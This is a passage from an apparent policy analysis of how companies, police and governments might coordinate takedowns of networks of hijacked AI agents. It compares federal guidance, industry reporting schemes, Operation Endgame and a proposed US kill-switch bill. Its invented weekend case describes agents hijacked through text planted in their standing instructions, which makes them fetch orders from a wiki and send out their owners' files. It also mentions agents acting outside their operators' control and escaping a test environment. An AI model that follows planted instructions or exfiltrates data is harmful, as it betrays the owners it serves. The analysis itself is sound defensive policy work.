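| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Technology companies and other organisations | Report incidents, if they have joined | Four business days for a first report |
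| Frontier Model Forum | Large American AI developers | Nothing, but members share warnings | Up to each member |

### Federal guidance and programmes

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents do something they shouldn't. Companies should build technical controls, prepare their staff, watch for unexpected activity and protect the monitoring systems from tampering. During an incident they should preserve evidence and shut down the activity, then check that containment works before restarting any agents. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

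These steps would suit a takedown, but the document seems to exclude hijacked agents. It defines a control incident as significant actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take, whereas a hijacked agent follows an attacker's directions. The document is also written mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents, though its practices may apply to businesses that deploy them. It therefore fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than an outbreak of something like AgentWorm.

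In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticised the practices for leaving victims exposed. One practice is for companies to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on it.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response plans. In practice, that leaves most of the work to agencies that already deal with cyberattacks. On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warned about programs that use AI agents to automate break-ins, such as ARTEX and HexStrike. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way (Greig,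 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

The alert advises organisations on protecting their own networks and does not mention taking down the attackers' systems. However, its advice to test containment measures and decide in advance who may carry them out would also help with a takedown. Without prior authorisation, an employee who discovers a hijacked agent at night may have to find a manager before disconnecting it.

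The FBI launched its Countershift programme on the same day. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reports that all 55 field offices will help businesses, utilities and local governments until 1 March. The six areas of work include preventing the theft of access keys, finding malicious code in trusted software and keeping services running during an attack. CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) will contribute expertise.

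Countershift is a defence campaign whose published aims include no new takedown powers, but it could help the FBI make earlier use of the powers it already used against Coreflood, Kelihos and Qakbot. Caputo notes that most businesses first deal with their local FBI office after an attack. A company that already knows whom to call may report a hijacked agent on the first day. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, as saying that the bureau wants to "streamline reporting" so that cases reach people who can respond immediately. Companies' contacts with their local offices will be less useful if the offices stop maintaining them in March.

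It is also unclear who in Washington would coordinate the agencies. President Trump's AI task force says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

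### Private companies as attackers

A presidential memorandum from summer 2026 created another possibility by ordering a programme in which approved companies, under federal control, can spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminal groups, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Companies may treat a group as a permitted target if intelligence agencies cannot show that it is connected to a foreign government.

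This could let a security firm disable a criminal's command server abroad without waiting for the local police. It would help less with the rest of an agent network, because the hijacked agents belong to innocent owners outside the criminal group. An attacker based in the United States would not be a foreign target, and a lone operator like the one behind BOSSAI might not count as a group.

Just Security says the government will probably let these companies use AI agents, since nothing in the memorandum excludes them. It recommends testing the agents on simulated networks first, monitoring them in real time, keeping logs that nobody can alter and including a way to stop the agents. It also calls for a narrower list of targets and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These precautions would matter in a takedown because criminals often rent space on servers that other customers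 share, and an agent sent to disable one customer's files could easily damage another's.

### What companies would report to each other

In August 2026 an industry alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Members would report any case where an AI system broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, along with certain near misses. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

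| Deadline | What a member would have to do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers if it has credible evidence that their data leaked |
| Four business days | Send the exchange a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on what it has fixed |

Unlike the federal practices, the draft covers hijacked agents. It states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a break-in by an agent would have to be reported whether or not an attacker had directed it. OpenAI confirmed its agents' use of DSEWiki only after Reuters reported it, which is a good argument for a duty to report. But the draft might not have covered that case, because editing a wiki that is open to everyone may not count as unauthorised access.

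Most of the deadlines are too long for a takedown. They suit the exchange's main purpose, which is to find recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the exchange was modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. Pilots have a reason to use that system because they can generally avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation. The exchange offers companies no comparable protection, so a report could lead to a lawsuit.

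Another Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback", but Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. Without them, the exchange would miss many of the accounts that hijacked agents use.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the largest cloud services, so a warning to these six companies could reach the providers of many of the models that agents use and many of the machines that agents run on.

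The forum cannot make a member close an account, and its membership has large gaps. Of the four models that CLOSEDQUORUM queries, only Gemini comes from one of its six member companies. People who run wikis or small hosting companies are not represented.

### Operation Endgame

Police have already built the kind of standing effort that an agent takedown might need. Europol's Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with an attack on several "droppers", programs that install other criminals' malware. Since then, police have kept returning with new targets. Europol's figures for the three largest rounds up to the end of 2025 are:

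| Round | Targets included | Servers taken down | Domains taken over | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, TrickBot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, TrickBot | About 300 | About 650 | Arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,000 | 20 | 1 arrest |

Europol gives investigators a shared command post, and its sister agency Eurojust helps prosecutors with legal requests between countries. National police carry out searches and seizures under their own laws. Security companies contribute technical analysis, and Shadowserver warns victims.

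The main advantage of repeated operations over a single one is that police can use evidence from one round to start the next. In 2024 police captured a database of the SmokeLoader botnet's customers, and in early 2025 they used it to find and detain some of those customers. A group that dissolves after each takedown would have to hand such leads to someone else.

The repeated rounds also reflect how often botnets come back. TrickBot was a target in both 2024 and 2025. The security firm Zscaler found a new version of DanaBot in November 2025, six months after police had disrupted it.

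Operation Endgame could work well against the businesses that support agent networks, such as sellers of stolen API keys, because they need customers and a stable address. It is too slow for the first days of an outbreak because police need months to prepare simultaneous searches in several countries, while an attacker can move the instructions for hijacked agents to a new web page in minutes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

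The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would let the US government order a company to restrict or shut down its AI system. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, called for Congress to act by the end of the year. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

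The draft law that Lieu published would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. CISA would revise the definitions of covered companies and models every year.

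The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A hijacked agent would probably meet this definition, since its owner did not intend the attacker's goal. An agent running on the attacker's own account might not, because the attacker would be its operator and would have intended its goal.

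The order would have to be proportionate, so the department could ask a provider to suspend a few thousand accounts and leave the model running. The company would have to preserve records and notify users. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company might have to comply for up to a week before it got an answer and could go to court. The text gives no right of appeal to customers who lose their service.

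Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so few could afford to refuse.

The European Commission already has related powers under the EU's AI Act. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the law, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. If the Commission evaluates a model and finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to reduce that risk. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay.

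These rules treat the model as a product that may be unsafe. They are poorly suited to a takedown, in which the model may be working normally and the problem is a few thousand hijacked agents. European investigators would still have to rely on national police and courts to act against those agents.

### Objections to a government shutdown power

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory kill switch would be a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The piece acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

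This difference weakens the comparison considerably. Model providers can already stop their models or close accounts. The bill would require them to keep that ability, but it would not let officials do either themselves. An attacker who got into a provider's control system could already cause an outage. The objection would be stronger if CISA's rules required a new remote connection for sending orders.

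CyberScoop's second objection is that foreign governments would avoid American agents if Washington could turn them off. Supporters reply that control builds trust. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". That may persuade an American bank, but a European ministry would worry about who could shut its agents down.

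The US government has already improvised a shutdown. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Foreign customers might find a law with graduated measures, a report to Congress and a route to court slightly more reassuring than that. It would reassure them more if a judge had to approve any order lasting longer than a day or two.

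Critics also doubt that revenue and computing power are good measures of danger. For example, the bill could not be used against Guan and colleagues' worm, because the worm needs no provider. Supporters could answer that the thresholds spare small companies and that CISA can change them, though this still leaves CISA with a lot of discretion.

The draft also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ends once agents escape from the test environment, and Congress could settle the question by writing that limit into the bill.

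The danger of shutting down too much is more relevant to hijacked agents. Suppose a provider has 10 million active API keys and attackers have hijacked 3,000 agents, each with its own key. Stopping the whole model would cut off more than 3,300 other keys for each hijacked one, including some that hospitals or utilities rely on. The bill directs the department, when it writes the rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the option of moving essential services to a backup or an older version of the model. For a takedown, the power to suspend particular accounts would be far more useful than the switch in the bill's title.

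### An invented case over one weekend

Suppose an attacker has hijacked 6,000 agents by planting text in their standing instructions. Every hour, the agents load a page on a public wiki and follow the orders there, which tell them to collect their owners' files. The agents send the files to a server that the attacker rents from a small hosting company in another country. Provider A runs the models for 3,000 of the agents, Provider B for 2,000 and Provider C, a smaller foreign company, for 1,000. Some owners run their agents on machines rented from a large cloud company.

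The first alert comes at 3 p.m. on a Friday.

| Hour | What happens | Who could act, and who had to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A bookkeeper notices that the office's agent has sent client files to an unknown server. The firm stops the agent and finds the planted text. | The firm controls its own agent. It has no general duty to tell the model provider. |
| 3 | The firm reports the text to Provider A. | Provider A's terms let it investigate. |
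| 6 | Provider A finds the text in requests from 3,000 agents and pauses them. | Provider A acts under its own terms, without an order. |
| 8 | Provider A sends the text and the wiki's address to the other companies, the wiki's owner and the FBI. | Nothing in this warning identifies a customer, so Provider A can share it freely. |
| 12 | Provider B pauses its 2,000 agents. Nobody at Provider C reads the warning. | Provider C could act but has no duty to check its inbox at the weekend. |
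| 20 | The cloud company finds machines that load the wiki page every hour. It emails their owners. | It could disconnect the machines but fears taking lawful businesses offline. |
| 26 | The attacker notices the missing agents and orders the rest to copy the planted text into shared documents. | The wiki's host could take the whole site offline but refuses to do so without a court order. |
| 36 | The FBI asks police in the small hosting company's country to preserve the server. | The FBI has no power to seize it there. |
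| 48 | The wiki's owner reads the warning, saves a copy of the page and removes the orders. | The owner could have done this at any time. |
| 60 | The local police copy the server and disconnect it. | They needed approval from their own court. |
| 66 | Provider C's staff arrive on Monday morning and pause its 1,000 agents. | Provider C acts under its own terms. |
| 72 | The network is idle, but the planted text remains in almost all the agents. | Nobody has the job of checking that owners remove it. |

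The providers' reaction times mattered more than their size. From the first alert, Provider A's agents spent 18,000 agent-hours under the attacker's control (3,000 agents for six hours). Provider B's spent 24,000, and Provider C's spent 66,000. Provider C had a sixth of the agents but accounted for 61% of the agent-hours. If it had acted when Provider B did, the total would have been half as large.

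The cloud company could have made up for some of this delay. If 400 of Provider C's agents ran on its machines, disconnecting those machines at hour 20 would have prevented 18,400 agent-hours. The company had fairly good evidence, because few people load an obscure wiki page every hour through the night. But it could have lost customers if it was wrong, and no rule required it to act sooner.

A list of the affected customers would have made the decision easier, and Provider A had part of one. US privacy law generally lets communications providers give customer records to other companies, but it protects the contents of messages more strictly. Providers can usually give either to the police only in response to a legal demand such as a court order, with the customer's consent, or in an emergency. It is unclear whether the law covers every model provider, and European privacy law or a customer's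 contract may be stricter. Provider A's lawyers could easily spend the weekend working out whether it could share its part of the list.

The current proposals would have changed little. If Provider A had belonged to the Shared AI Findings Exchange, its first report would have been due the following Thursday. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered Provider C, because its revenue is too low. Countershift might have led the bookkeeper's firm to call the FBI on Friday afternoon, which would have given investigators eight more hours to contact the foreign police.

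### Three ways to organise a response

| | Ad hoc trust group | Standing industry body | Government-led centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | People whom existing members know | Companies that sign an agreement | Agencies, with companies as partners |
| Who answers on a Saturday night | Whoever is awake | A paid employee | An officer on duty |
| How it makes a company act | Personal persuasion | Membership rules | Court orders, where the law allows them |
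| Main weakness | Nobody has to stay | Outsiders can ignore it | Foreign companies may not trust it |

An ad hoc group could start work immediately. In the invented case, an engineer at Provider A might have reached Provider C on Friday night through a friend there. The Conficker group began this way, but it left out useful people whom no member knew.

Personal contacts also become harder to maintain as more companies take part. A network of *n* organisations has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that may need to reach each other. The seven parties that have to cooperate in the invented case (three providers, two hosting companies, the wiki's owner and the FBI) form 21 pairs, while an alliance of 120 organisations has 7,140. If everyone reports to one office, that office needs only 120 sets of contact details.

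A standing industry body could run an office with one person on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays. Five is also the most that any of the Conficker group's members wanted to hire. The body could require members to answer urgent warnings within two hours and settle in advance which customer details they may share. It could also keep a list of people who can disconnect a machine or remove a page outside office hours.

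Competitors who agree to act together must be careful about antitrust law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. A joint decision to suspend a customer is riskier, so the body should supply evidence and let each company decide. The body would also need to help non-members. A volunteer who runs a wiki will not pay fees or sign an agreement, but could phone the body to check whether a warning is genuine.

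A government-led centre can seize servers and ask foreign police for help, which companies cannot do. It may also have intelligence about who is behind an attack. But companies may hesitate to share customers' information with an agency that could use it for other investigations, and a French or Chinese provider has further reasons to be wary of an American centre. The centre would also depend on politics, as CISA's absence from the White House task force shows. Europol avoids some of these problems because each country keeps control of its own police work.

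In the invented case, most of the delay came from unread messages and unclear rules on sharing, which an industry body could fix. Only the seizure of the server needed the police. This favours having an industry body coordinate the first hours of the response, with a named police contact for steps that require legal force. The ranking would change if Provider C had read the warning and refused to act, because an industry body could only have tried to persuade it.

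An industry body could test its response before a real attack by planting a harmless marker in a few volunteers' agents, sending out a warning on a Saturday night and measuring how long each company takes to find and pause the marked agents. It could then work first with the companies that did not respond until Monday to make them faster.
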